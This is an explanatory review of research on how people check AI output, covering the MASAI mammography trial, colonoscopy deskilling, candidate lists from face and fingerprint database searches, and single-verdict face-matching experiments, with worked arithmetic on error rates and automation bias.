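| Examinations the AI considered normal | Label available to at least one radiologist | Label hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
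| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 | 13 | 23 |

If the AI group had matched the control group's rate, radiologists would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20. Omission errors would produce this pattern, and 16 missed cancers would be easy to overlook beside the 204 found after safety-net alerts. But the difference is small enough that chance could plausibly explain it. Radiologists also recalled slightly more of these women when the label was available, which would be odd if the label had made them careless. Some radiologists may have noticed something suspicious and switched programs before filing their report, which would have moved those cancers to the control group.

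The same figures show that the human check adds little for these examinations. In the AI group, it found 20 cancers and led to 1,885 needless recalls, or about 94 per cancer. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if no radiologist read the examinations labelled "normal", the programme would still find 16.7% more cancers than the control group and would recall 15% fewer women.

To measure omission errors properly, a trial would have to take the cancers the AI misses and compare how many of them radiologists find with and without its output. The MASAI researchers could do part of this by running the software on the control group's stored mammograms and counting the low-scoring cancers in both groups, including interval cancers. They would also need to check which interval cancers were visible at screening. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists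 and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists looked again at 119 Swiss cases and judged that 31% had visible signs of cancer. If the AI group had more low-scoring interval cancers that were visible at screening than the control group, that would suggest the scores had led radiologists to miss them.

Even a trial as large as MASAI may contain too few of these cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the software version used in MASAI gave its top score to 45% of interval cancers. If the other 55% of the 82 interval cancers in MASAI's AI group had lower scores, and 31% of those were visible, there would be only about 14 cancers to measure. Low-scoring examinations also had one reader in the AI group and two in the control group, so the effect of losing the second reader could look like automation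 bias. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to hide the scores from some of the single readers.

### AI as the first of two readers

Radiologists don't always defer to AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists acted as second readers for the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They saw boxes that either an AI or one of five other radiologists had drawn around suspicious areas, and they made the final decision. For each case, the researchers randomly assigned the source of the boxes and whether the second reader knew it.

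The final decision was correct in 80.8% of cases when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did. The study's abstract gives 80.8% as the AI's own accuracy, but that was 74.0%. The AI found about as many cancers as the average first radiologist, but its specificity was 71.5%, compared with 84.5% for the radiologist, so it gave the second readers many more false alarms to correct.

The researchers used two logistic regressions to separate the AI's accuracy from the second readers' behaviour. A logistic regression estimates how a factor multiplies the odds of an outcome, in this case a correct final decision. They also accounted for several readings coming from the same woman. The first model only compared cases where the AI went first with cases where a radiologist did. It gave an odds ratio of 0.75, meaning the odds of a correct decision were 25% lower when the AI went first.

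The second model also adjusted for whether the first opinion was right, and the odds ratio became 2.14. For example, if second readers corrected 40% of a radiologist's wrong opinions, the model would predict that they corrected about 59% of the AI's. The two results are compatible because second readers could correct a larger share of the AI's errors and still leave more errors uncorrected.

This is good evidence against a general rule that people defer to machines, but weaker evidence that people distrust them. The second model uses the same odds ratio for right and wrong first opinions, so it doesn't separately test whether readers were better at rejecting the AI's mistakes. In 13 readings, they also dismissed a cancer that the AI had found, but they never dismissed one that a radiologist had found.

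Some of the AI's mistakes were also much easier to spot than others. Second readers corrected 63% of its false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those about benign masses. A radiologist's false alarms are probably harder to spot on average than the AI's, because one expert has already misread the image.

Telling second readers whether the AI or a radiologist had gone first raised the share of readings in which they corrected an error, from 13.6% to 19.1%. The researchers randomised whether readers were told, so this result is stronger evidence about behaviour than the odds ratio of 2.14. But the percentages combine AI-first and radiologist-first readings, so they don't show that readers became more critical of the AI in particular.

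The second readers had also read a summary of the AI's usual mistakes and practised on ten cases, which may have made them warier than radiologists in a busy clinic. Their decisions would have led to the recall of 17% to 21% of women in a normal screening population, compared with about 2% in MASAI, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real screening.

### Loss of unaided skill

Regular use of AI could also make people worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this at four Polish colonoscopy centres, where 19 experienced doctors began using AI that highlights possible growths on live video. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

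The fall of six percentage points is probably not chance, but a before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused it. The patients may have differed, and the centres did far more colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 in total, so the doctors may have had less time for each. Even with AI, doctors in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Sánchez lists colonoscopy among the tasks with the strongest evidence that AI helps. If it helped here too, something else had probably made adenomas rarer or harder to find.

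Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Doctors who are used to AI may search less carefully when it is off, although they could still search as well as before if they tried. Testing the same doctors on a fixed set of videos before and after months with AI, and asking them to search as carefully as possible each time, could help distinguish lost skill from less careful searching.

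MASAI provides some indirect evidence from mammography. Its 16 radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide whether to use AI, so the control group shows how regular AI users perform unaided. Without AI, they found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women over the 20 months of the trial, about the same as the programme's rate beforehand. The rate was 5.1 among the first 40,000 women in the control group and about 4.6 among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. But these radiologists still did about half of their sessions without AI, and radiologists who use it for every mammogram would not get that practice.

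## How does a list of possible matches change the checker's errors?

Radiologists see the whole image, so they can find cancers that the software missed. But examiners who search databases of faces or fingerprints depend on the software's list of candidates, because nobody can look through a million photos. At most one person on the list can be the right one. People make many mistakes on such lists, and they make more when the list is longer or the look-alikes are closer. It is less certain whether examiners also defer to the software's ranking and scores.

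### The arithmetic of a one-to-many search

A one-to-many search compares the probe with every record in a database and gives each comparison a similarity score. Some systems return every record that scores above a threshold. Others return a fixed number of the highest-scoring records, however low their scores. The false-match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold.

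Suppose the police search one million records at a false-match rate of 1 in 100,000. If the person they want is not in the database, every comparison is between different people, and the average number of false candidates is

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10

The software makes a million comparisons for every probe, so even a specificity of 99.999%, which would be extraordinary in breast screening, produces about 10 false candidates per search. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of an empty list is about 1 in 22,000. If the person is in the database and scores above the threshold, the list has about 11 candidates, one of them right. If the person is in the database for only half of all searches, about one candidate in 21 is right.

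Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, point out that a one-to-many search therefore needs a higher threshold than a comparison of one photo with one record. To reduce the chance of any false candidate in this example to about 1 in 100, the false-match rate would have to be 1 in 100 million, and a threshold that high would exclude more true matches.

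The false candidates that pass a high threshold are also harder to reject. When Edakoth and colleagues showed untrained reviewers single pairs of faces, the reviewers accepted under 10% of the false matches from the loosest setting and over 20% of those from a setting a hundred times stricter. The stricter setting would still lead to fewer false identifications, because the list would have a hundredth as many false candidates and the reviewer would be only a little over twice as likely to accept each one.

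A match from a search is also weaker evidence than the same match with someone who was already a suspect. If a threshold lets through nearly all true matches and 1 in 100,000 photos of other people, a search of a million records will produce about ten coincidental matches. But if other evidence had already made it an even bet that a particular man was the burglar, and his photo scored above that threshold, the chance that he was the wrong man would be about 1 in 100,000. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, suggest that fingerprint examiners need a stricter standard of similarity for matches from a database. They found no guidelines from professional bodies or dozens of laboratories on how to adjust the standard.

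A larger database returns more false candidates, and the most similar stranger in it is also a closer match, much as the tallest of 24,000 people is usually taller than the tallest of 500. The true match's score stays the same however many strangers the database contains.

Using police booking photos of Black men, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, searched collections of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 photos for the stranger most similar to each probe photo. That stranger's average similarity score rose from 0.18 to 0.25 to 0.41, on a scale where identical images score 1. Collection size may not explain the whole increase, since making the collection ten times larger added 0.07, while making it about five times larger again added 0.16. The largest collection came from a later release of the photo archive,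 which may have differed in other ways.

According to Argueta and colleagues, search accuracy depends most on how many people in the database are from the same demographic group as the person in the probe. Doubling the number of men makes searches for men less accurate but barely affects searches for women.

### Lists of eight passport photos

With a list, the checker can choose the wrong person while the right one is on the screen, which can't happen with a single alert. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a study of how well people recognise low-resolution faces, defines a false positive identification as selecting the wrong person and a false negative identification as failing to select someone who is in the database. Choosing a look-alike over the right person therefore counts as both. False negatives also include searches in which the software never returned the right record. Those are omission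 errors, and the checker has little chance of avoiding them.

The Australian passport office searches for applicants who already hold a passport under another name. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) recreated this check in an experiment with real application photos. The office's software searched more than a million passport photos and returned the eight most similar to each applicant. On half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring of the eight with an earlier photo of the applicant. They shuffled each list, then asked participants to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant was not in the list.

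In the first experiment, 36 students completed 300 lists each. They were correct on 45.1% of the lists for adult applicants, 41.1% for adolescents and 39.0% for children. Guessing at random among the nine possible answers would give about 11%, so the students could clearly tell some faces apart. But someone who always answered "not there" would have been correct on 50% of the lists, while catching no fraud.

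The second experiment compared untrained people with passport staff and limited everyone to 18 seconds per list.

| Group | Number of people | Lists answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport reviewers, who check lists as one of many duties | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The reviewers did no better than untrained people, although passport officers who use the software check an average of 60 lists a day. Years in the job made no clear difference. The specialists were about 20 percentage points more accurate than both groups. When the applicant was on the list, they wrongly answered "not there" about as often as everyone else, but they chose the wrong person much less often. The experiment included only seven specialists, so the size of their advantage is uncertain, and it can't show whether that advantage came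 from training, feedback from colleagues or natural ability.

These error rates measure how hard the task is rather than automation bias, because White and colleagues had no unaided condition. One would be hard to design, since nobody could search a million passports by eye. Participants also saw no scores, and the photos were in random order, so they couldn't defer to the software's top match. They could have made all of these mistakes simply because two strangers looked alike.

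Halving the software's benchmark accuracy, as White and colleagues suggest, is too simple a way to estimate how well the software and the person do together. Half of the lists in their experiment contained the applicant, whereas by one estimate only about 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. If a reviewer checked 60 lists a day and wrongly chose someone on half of those without a match, roughly as often as in the experiment, they would make about 30 false identifications a day and see a real fraud about once every seven working days. No passport office could work with that many errors, so reviewers presumably demand a much closer resemblance at work. That would reduce false identifications but also lead them to miss more of the few real matches, as in the low-prevalence effect.

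### Do closer look-alikes cause more mistakes?

The passport experiment was difficult partly because the two photos of an adult applicant were taken nearly ten years apart on average. But that can't explain why participants so often chose someone when the applicant wasn't on the list. The average error rate was 30% in an older experiment that also used ten photos per list, but where people had selected the non-matching faces from a much smaller collection. White and colleagues infer that software searching a huge database finds strangers who are harder to tell apart from the applicant than those people select. The two experiments used different participants and photos, so the comparison is only suggestive.

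In the second experiment, participants were correct on 52.3% of lists for non-white applicants and 48.1% for white ones, the opposite of what usually happens when mostly white participants match faces. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had far more potential look-alikes to choose from when the applicant was white. The result fits the point about demographic groups, but the researchers made this comparison after seeing the results, and it could have other explanations.

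Argueta and colleagues tested the effect of look-alikes directly, but on witnesses' memories rather than a checker's side-by-side comparison. 104 students studied photos of a man, took a short break and then viewed a police-style lineup of six photos, one at a time. In most of the lineups, the stranger whom the software had scored as most similar to the man took his place. The other five photos stayed the same.

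| Photos searched to find the look-alike | Students who chose the look-alike | Students who chose one of the other five | Average for each of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 6.4% |
| 5,000 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 6.8% |
| 24,000 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 8.5% |

Students chose a look-alike from the smaller collections only slightly more often than any other photo in the lineup. They chose one from the largest collection more than twice as often as the average for the other photos. Only six look-alikes came from that collection, so a few unusually good ones could have produced much of the increase. Students who made a choice were more confident when the look-alike came from the largest collection than when it came from the middle one, but not clearly more confident than when it came from the smallest. This is weak evidence that larger databases make people more confident in their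 mistakes.

Police databases can hold tens of millions of records. Dror and Wertheim cite the investigation of the Madrid train bombings, in which a search on that scale found a fingerprint so similar to the one from the case that it contributed to a false identification.

Better software can have the same effect as a larger database. Argueta and colleagues describe an experiment by Clothier and colleagues (2024) that compared candidate lists from an older face-recognition algorithm and a newer one. With the newer algorithm's lists, checkers made more false identifications and were worse at finding the right person when that person was on the list. The newer algorithm measures resemblance better, so the strangers it ranks highly look more like the probe.

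A police force could still find more people by upgrading its software, even if examiners choose less accurately from the new lists. In the benchmark that White and colleagues cite, leading algorithms put the right person in the top ten for between 80% and 97% of probes. If an examiner picks the right person from 70% of the lists that contain them, a system with the 80% algorithm finds 56% of the people it searches for. With the 97% algorithm, the examiner's success rate could fall to 58% before the system found fewer. But when the person isn't in the database, there is no correct match to find, so the better algorithm has no benefit to offset the extra false identifications.

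### Longer lists

A longer list involves the same trade-off, since it is more likely to include the right person but also gives the examiner more strangers to reject. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, tested how list length affects people who check faces, using inexperienced reviewers in one experiment and experienced reviewers in another. Argueta and colleagues report that the experienced reviewers were Australian government employees and that the lists had 10, 50 or 100 photos.

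With 100 photos, both groups made more false identifications and found the right person less often. They were also slower and less confident. Experience did not remove the problem, which fits the passport reviewers' results.

Simple arithmetic would predict the rise in false identifications. If an examiner has a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each stranger, the chance of accepting at least one is about 10% on a list of ten and 63% on a list of 100. The real increase should be smaller, because strangers further down the list look less like the probe. The fall in correct identifications is more damaging, since the reason for showing a longer list is to find the right person. Suppose that extending a list from 10 photos to 100 raises the chance that it includes the right person from 90% to 95%. An examiner who finds that person on 70% of the short lists that include them must do so on more than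 66% of the long ones, or the extension will reduce the number of correct identifications.

Heyer and colleagues also found that correct answers tended to be quick. They attribute this to people either recognising the right face early or searching without success and then guessing. If they are right, telling reviewers to hurry would not help, because an easy list makes answers both quick and correct.

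### A hidden test of fingerprint examiners

None of these experiments shows whether people defer to the software's ranking. To test that, researchers can move the right answer up or down the list and leave the images unchanged. Dror and Wertheim did this with 23 working fingerprint examiners, who compared the prints on a remote system as part of their normal casework and did not know they were in a study.

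Each examiner received 160 latent prints (partial prints of the kind people leave at crime scenes), all of low or medium quality. Each print came with a list of 10 or 20 candidates from an automated search, and about half of the lists contained the matching print. The match for a given latent print was first on the list for some examiners, second or third for others, and near the end or last for others. The examiners had to judge every candidate as an identification, an exclusion or inconclusive, even after finding a match. They made 55,200 comparisons in total.

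The examiners failed to identify the matching print 27.4% of the time. Its position made little difference overall.

| Position of the matching print | Missed |
|---|---|
| First | 26.2% |
| Second or third | 28.3% |
| 8th of 10 or 15th of 20 | 31.3% |
| Last | 26.3% |

The average for the three lower positions is 28.6%, so moving the match from the top raised the miss rate by about 2.4 percentage points. By a rough calculation, the true effect could be anywhere from a decrease of about two points to an increase of six or seven.

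Dror and Wertheim nevertheless conclude that the matching print's position on the list affects how often examiners miss it when they work quickly. Examiners spent longer on the matching print when it was first, and they missed more matches when they spent less time. They missed the match more often when it was lower on the list, but only in quick comparisons.

The researchers assigned positions at random, but the examiners chose how long to look, and position influenced that choice. This makes the result for quick comparisons hard to interpret. If examiners normally spend longer on the first candidate, a quick decision there may mean that the match was obvious, while a quick decision further down may only mean that the examiner was in a hurry. The quick comparisons at the top would then be easier, and examiners would miss fewer matches there even if position had no effect on accuracy.

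The examiners made 49 false identifications, or 0.09% of all comparisons. In 37 of these cases, they had marked more than one print on the same list as a match, which they knew was impossible, so they may have clicked the wrong button. The other 12 amount to about one error for every 300 lists. Whether or not the 37 are counted, the false identifications were mostly in the top two positions on the lists.

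The wrong candidates near the top were probably also the most similar to the latent print, so these errors may not show deference to the software. The researchers had moved only the matching print. Dror and Wertheim reply that some false identifications occurred on lists that also contained the match, which should have been more similar still. But an examiner who fails to recognise a smudged match can still mistake the most similar of the other prints for it. There were also only four such errors on the 20-candidate lists that contained the match, and none remain once possible clerical errors are excluded.

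The low rate of false identifications is also an unreliable guide to casework, because the search covered only about 3,000 sets of prints and would have found far fewer close look-alikes than a search of tens of millions.

### Reordered lists and altered scores

Dror and Wertheim ran two further experiments of about the same size with new prints. In the first, they kept some lists in the software's order and shuffled others. They also exaggerated the gaps between the similarity scores on some lists.

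Examiners' odds of missing a match were almost 50% higher on the reordered lists. This is better evidence of deference than the original experiment gave, since it doesn't depend on how long examiners chose to look. But reordering also lowered the matching print's average score from about 2,900 to 1,500, so either the lower rank or the lower score could have caused the extra misses. Exaggerating the gaps between scores made no clear difference to misses.

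In the last experiment, the researchers varied the order, the scores and the position of the match together. None of these had an overall effect on misses, and position no longer affected how long examiners looked. Some combinations of factors seemed to matter, but several of these effects contradicted the researchers' predictions, and they came from a statistical model that had selected among many possible combinations. The report's conclusion that scores didn't affect examiners fairly describes the overall results, but it doesn't rule out smaller effects, particularly since examiners looked longer at candidates with higher scores.

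### Confidence scores and criminal records

In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) tested how confidence scores affect face matching. They asked 149 American adults, recruited online, to compare a photo of a criminal suspect with three candidates that a facial recognition program had supposedly found. None of the three was the suspect. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84.

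In a second task, with different faces, the candidates had short biographies instead of scores. One had convictions for similar crimes, one had been in prison when the crime took place, and one had served in the US Coast Guard. The researchers again assigned these details at random.

| Information shown with the face | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of all choices |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
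| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Similar past crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Coast Guard service | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The shares cover only people who chose a candidate, 110 in the first task and 84 in the second. Participants rated a face as more similar to the suspect when it had a higher score, but they were no more likely to choose it. With the biographies, the effect on ratings was weaker, but about half of those who chose someone picked the man with similar convictions.

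The effect on ratings may not come entirely from the scores. The candidate with a score of 98 always appeared first and the one with 84 last, so people may have given higher ratings to the first face they saw. They may also have treated the score as a hint about what rating to give, then relied on the faces when they had to name a culprit. The even split in choices is encouraging, but with 110 people it doesn't rule out a moderate effect, since the true share of people choosing the top-scored candidate could plausibly be as high as about 44%.

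Stewart and Kukucka can't show that biographies influence people more than scores do, because all the faces in the score task were white and all those in the biography task were Black. Most participants were white, and people generally find faces of another race harder to compare, so they may have relied more on other information when the faces were Black. Many participants also seem to have paid little attention. When asked which of six statements about the candidates were true, only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two errors. That may be why more people chose the man who could not have committed the crime because he was in prison than chose the man from the Coast Guard.

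Relying on a criminal record isn't automation bias, even when the record appears on the same screen as the match. The record could sometimes help an examiner pick the right person, since people with similar convictions may be more likely to have committed the crime. But the examiner's job is to say whether two faces match. If the record has influenced that judgment, a court or detective who then considers the record separately will count it twice.

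### Which effects are well supported?

The evidence is strongest for the two features that make the task harder whether or not anyone trusts the machine.

| Feature of the list | Apparent effect | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Close look-alikes | More false identifications | Good. Several experiments agree, and the arithmetic of large databases predicts it. |
| Length | More false identifications and fewer correct ones | Fairly good. Novices and experienced reviewers showed the same pattern. |
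| Rank | More false identifications near the top, and perhaps more misses lower down | Mixed. Similarity could explain the false identifications, and the effect on misses was inconsistent. |
| Confidence scores | Higher similarity ratings, with no clear change in choices | Weak. Score and position changed together in the main test with faces. |

Most participants in the experiments on look-alikes were novices or students, and the largest database tested was far smaller than those the police use. A larger database should make the problem worse, so these experiments probably understate it. The results on list length come from a single set of experiments, though the participants included people who do the job.

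The evidence on rank is unusually realistic because the examiners believed they were doing real casework, but later papers sometimes make it sound more conclusive than it is. In the original experiment, the researchers randomised only the position of the matching print, and examiners identified it about equally often wherever it was. Stewart and Kukucka, for example, write instead that the researchers randomised the order of the search results and that examiners more often declared the top print a match, whether or not it was.

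Rank may matter more in some laboratories than it did in this study. Dror and Wertheim note that some jurisdictions let examiners stop once they have identified a candidate, whereas the examiners in this study had to compare every print on the list. An examiner who stops after a false identification at the top will not see a true match further down.

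## Do people correct a face-matching system's single verdict?

In many identity checks, the software compares a person with a single photo, rather than a list of candidates, and gives one verdict. The checker decides whether the two faces match. In experiments, people do better with an accurate system's verdicts than without them, but worse than the system does alone. They miss some of its errors and overturn a larger number of its correct verdicts.

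### One traveller and one photo

An airport e-gate reads the digital photo stored in a passport and takes a new photo of the traveller. Software turns each photo into a list of numbers and calculates how similar the two lists are. The gate opens if the score is above a threshold; otherwise, or if the software can't process a photo, an officer compares the faces. Officers may also watch the gates for travellers whom the software has wrongly accepted.

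On images like those in government databases, current software can miss fewer than 1% of true matches while wrongly matching fewer than one in a million pairs of different people, according to Edakoth and colleagues. Untrained people make errors on 10% to 30% of pairs in standard tests with unfamiliar faces. These figures aren't directly comparable, because software tests often pair every face with every other, while psychologists choose difficult pairs. But the gap is also large when people and software judge the same faces. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022), the algorithm was right on all 168 pairs in a demanding test, while unaided participants averaged about 76%.

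People also reject many true matches. The 801 reviewers in Edakoth's experiment, who saw no verdicts, failed to confirm a third of the true matches, although the software had accepted all of them. These were the least similar true matches above the strictest threshold. Three-quarters of the pairs showed different people, which may have made reviewers more likely to answer "different".

### How a stated verdict shifts a judgment

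Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how a verdict affects a person's own judgment. They analysed the answers of 343 volunteers, who rated 12 pairs of faces on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. Some volunteers saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from a computer or from another person. The researchers assigned the labels so that each pair appeared with both, which made the labels right half the time.

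| Label | True matches accepted | Different people accepted as a match | d′ | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

Fysh and Bindemann, who had run a similar experiment, suggested that labels draw attention away from the faces. If so, the labels should lower d′, a measure of how well people tell matches from mismatches. Howard and colleagues found no clear fall in d′. They concluded that the labels changed how much similarity people required before answering "same", but not how well they could tell faces apart.

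The data don't quite distinguish a small, constant shift in the criterion from occasional copying of the label. If volunteers copied the label on 7% of pairs without looking at the faces, and judged the other 93% as usual, they would accept 72% of true matches and 25% of mismatches when the label was "same person". When it was "different people", they would accept 65% and 18%. These figures are almost identical to the real ones, and d′ would fall by only about 0.1, too little for the experiment to detect.

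On either account, the faces determined most of the answers. The average rating differed by 0.39 of a step between the two labels. Howard and colleagues describe the effect as a full step on the rating scale, but this applies only around the "not sure" midpoint. The effect was about the same size whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a person, even though volunteers more often said they distrusted other people's identifications.

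An ideal checker would make the same kind of shift if the labels were reliable. Howard's labels were useless, but the volunteers couldn't have known that in advance.

### Overruling an accurate system

Carragher and Hancock used more realistic verdicts and measured how well people did alone. In five experiments, participants recruited online judged 84 pairs of faces unaided and then another 84 with a verdict under each pair. The real algorithm had made no errors on these faces, so the researchers created some by reversing its verdicts. In the first four experiments, they reversed the verdicts on the pairs closest to the algorithm's threshold. In the last, they reversed them on pairs that people had found either very easy or very hard.

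| System's accuracy | Condition | People alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | Verdict only | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| 97.6% | Verdict and similarity score | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| 92.9% | Accuracy disclosed | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 92.9% | Accuracy not disclosed | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 54.8% | Accuracy disclosed | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| 54.8% | Accuracy not disclosed | 76.0% | 75.0% |
| 90.5% | Errors on pairs people find easy | 75.3% | 82.9% |
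| 90.5% | Errors on pairs people find hard | 76.5% | 83.1% |

Control groups who saw no verdicts barely changed between the two halves, so practice doesn't explain the gains. The similarity score made no clear difference to accuracy, and neither did knowing how reliable the system was.

Most of the remaining mistakes came from rejecting correct verdicts. In the first experiment, people read beforehand that the system would be right 97.6% of the time. It was wrong on two of the 84 pairs, while people using it were wrong on about 14. Even if they accepted both of its wrong verdicts, they must have overruled about 12 correct ones.

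Participants failed to outperform the system even when it erred only on easy pairs, each of which at least 89% of people had judged correctly without help. Carragher and Hancock had expected them to do better than the system, because they should have noticed its errors on these pairs and could have followed it on the rest. Wrong verdicts lowered their accuracy on the easy pairs, though by less than on the hard pairs, and overall these participants did no better than the group whose system erred on hard pairs. A wrong verdict can evidently make some people doubt a judgment they would otherwise get right.

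The system with 54.8% accuracy did not measurably reduce people's accuracy, which Carragher and Hancock take as a sign that people can roughly gauge how good a system is. They didn't simply copy its verdicts, or their accuracy would have fallen to 55%. But an unchanged average doesn't show that they ignored the system. Howard's labels also left average accuracy almost unchanged, because correct labels raised it about as much as wrong ones lowered it.

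Planted errors may differ from real ones. Some real errors are obvious to people, such as matching two people who appear to be of different sexes. Others are hard for both people and algorithms. Carragher and Hancock found that people tended to struggle with true matches that the algorithm scored as less similar. The choice of algorithm may matter too. In Edakoth's experiment, reviewers accepted false matches from some algorithms almost twice as often as false matches from other, about equally accurate algorithms. However, each algorithm contributed only three pairs at each security setting, so a few unusual faces could account for much of the difference.

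### Trust brings larger gains and more missed errors

If people overrule an accurate system too often, those who trust it should gain more from it. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) tested this with 160 Americans in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*. Each person judged 40 pairs of faces alone and 40 with a system that was right on 38 of them. Average accuracy rose from 82.2% alone to 91.3% with the system, still below the system's own 95%. The reported averages imply that people corrected about 1.1 of the system's two errors and overturned about 2.6 of its 38 correct verdicts.

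Before using the system, 130 participants said they trusted it to help them and 30 said they didn't. Accuracy rose by a median of 10 percentage points among those who trusted it and 6.25 among those who didn't. But on the two pairs the system got wrong, those who trusted it averaged only 1.06 correct answers, compared with 1.33 for those who didn't. Both groups had averaged about 1.6 out of two on similar pairs shown without a verdict.

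Distrust of the system was associated with catching about 0.25 more errors per 40 pairs, but also with a gain that was smaller by about 1.5 correct answers. A warning that makes people more suspicious could therefore help them catch more of the system's errors while making them less accurate overall. That might still be worthwhile where accepting a false match is far worse than rejecting a true one.

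The experiment can't show that a warning would have this effect, because the researchers measured trust but did not change it. The error-catching result also comes from an exploratory analysis with only 30 people in the distrustful group. Those who trusted the system seem to have started with slightly lower accuracy, which left them more room to improve.

### Rare mismatches and a system that made no errors

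At a real border, almost everyone carries their own passport. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, made their experiments more realistic by making only 16 of 160 pairs mismatches and using a real system's unaltered output. They told participants, all from London, that about 10% of pairs would be mismatches and that the system had been over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. Participants judged each pair first without the system's output, then with it. One group of 54 saw a similarity score, with 0.5 as the threshold for a match, and another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

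The system was right on every pair, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 100%, but nobody did. Both groups improved by about the same amount and were equally good at telling matches from mismatches, but the group shown only the verdict was more inclined to answer "match" and so missed more mismatches.

Mueller and colleagues attribute this to the constant repetition of "match" verdicts, which the scores softened by showing that some matches were closer calls than others. But the bare verdict may not have added much bias of its own. In a follow-up experiment, 111 people judged the same faces without any system, and their criterion did not clearly differ from the verdict group's. The people shown scores leaned less towards "match" than either of these groups. The researchers ran the experiments one after another and did not randomly assign people between them, so differences between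 the groups could also have contributed.

The two displays also affected confidence differently. People who saw scores became more confident when the score was far from the threshold, but their confidence changed little when it was close. People who saw only a verdict gained about as much confidence on close calls as on clear ones, which Mueller and colleagues call overconfidence. The extra confidence was justified here because every verdict was correct, but it would be risky with a system that sometimes gets close calls wrong.

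Because the system made no errors, these experiments measured only whether people overruled correct output. They found no link between trust in AI and accuracy with the system, unlike the American experiment. This may be because Mueller and colleagues asked about attitudes to AI in general, while Carragher and colleagues asked about trust in the system that participants were about to use. People in the London study who thought the system was more accurate did tend to do better with it.

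### Average accuracy and rare errors

In the American trust experiment, two groups of eight people scored exactly 95% with the system. One group accepted every verdict, while the other corrected both of the system's errors but overturned two correct verdicts. Only the second group would have been useful as a safeguard against the system's errors.

An organisation that wants the highest average accuracy can average people's judgements with an algorithm's scores, without showing anyone a verdict. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, did this with ratings of 84 pairs of faces from 73 participants, who ranged from students to forensic examiners and had not seen the algorithm's similarity scores. The algorithm alone had an area under the curve of 0.947, and averaging raised this to a mean of 0.962. But a quarter of the person-algorithm pairings did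 worse than the algorithm alone. Averaging generally helped only if the person's area under the curve was higher than the algorithm's or no more than about 0.09 below it.

Newer software leaves less room for this kind of gain, since the algorithm that Carragher and Hancock used made no errors on the same test. Averaging also makes nobody responsible for stopping a particular false match. If the software gives a wrong pair a very high score, that score can outweigh the person's doubts.

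A person can catch rare errors only by reviewing the cases in which they occur. Suppose a million travellers use e-gates, and 100 of them carry someone else's passport. The gates stop 95 of these impostors and let the other five through without an officer checking them. The gates also stop 5% of the genuine travellers, the most that European border rules allow, so officers have roughly 50,000 people to check. If they accept 17% of the impostors they check, as Howard's volunteers did with mismatches labelled "different people", they let in 16, over three times as many as the gates missed.

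To catch those five, officers would have to check the other 950,000 travellers. If they wrongly stopped 1% of them, they would delay about 9,500 people and find at most five impostors.

Real officers can question a traveller and inspect the passport, so they may do better than the volunteers. But only about one in 500 of the people they check would be an impostor. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed about a quarter of mismatches when half of the pairs were mismatches, but nearly half when only 10% were. Officers are still needed in this example to let through the 50,000 genuine travellers who were falsely rejected, but correcting those rejections does little to protect against false matches.

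### Faces with too few pixels

A human check adds least when a photo has enough detail for the software but too little for people. *Peepers & Pixels* tested this with 100 untrained people, who compared sharp police photos with shrunken ones. It measured resolution in pixels between the eyes. According to guidance from an American forensic standards body, face-recognition systems typically work better with 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes. Participants had up to 15 seconds for each pair and saw no verdict from the software.

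| Pixels between the eyes | People correct | Algorithm correct |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66% | 97% |
| 20 | 64% | 98% |
| 15 | 58% | 100% |
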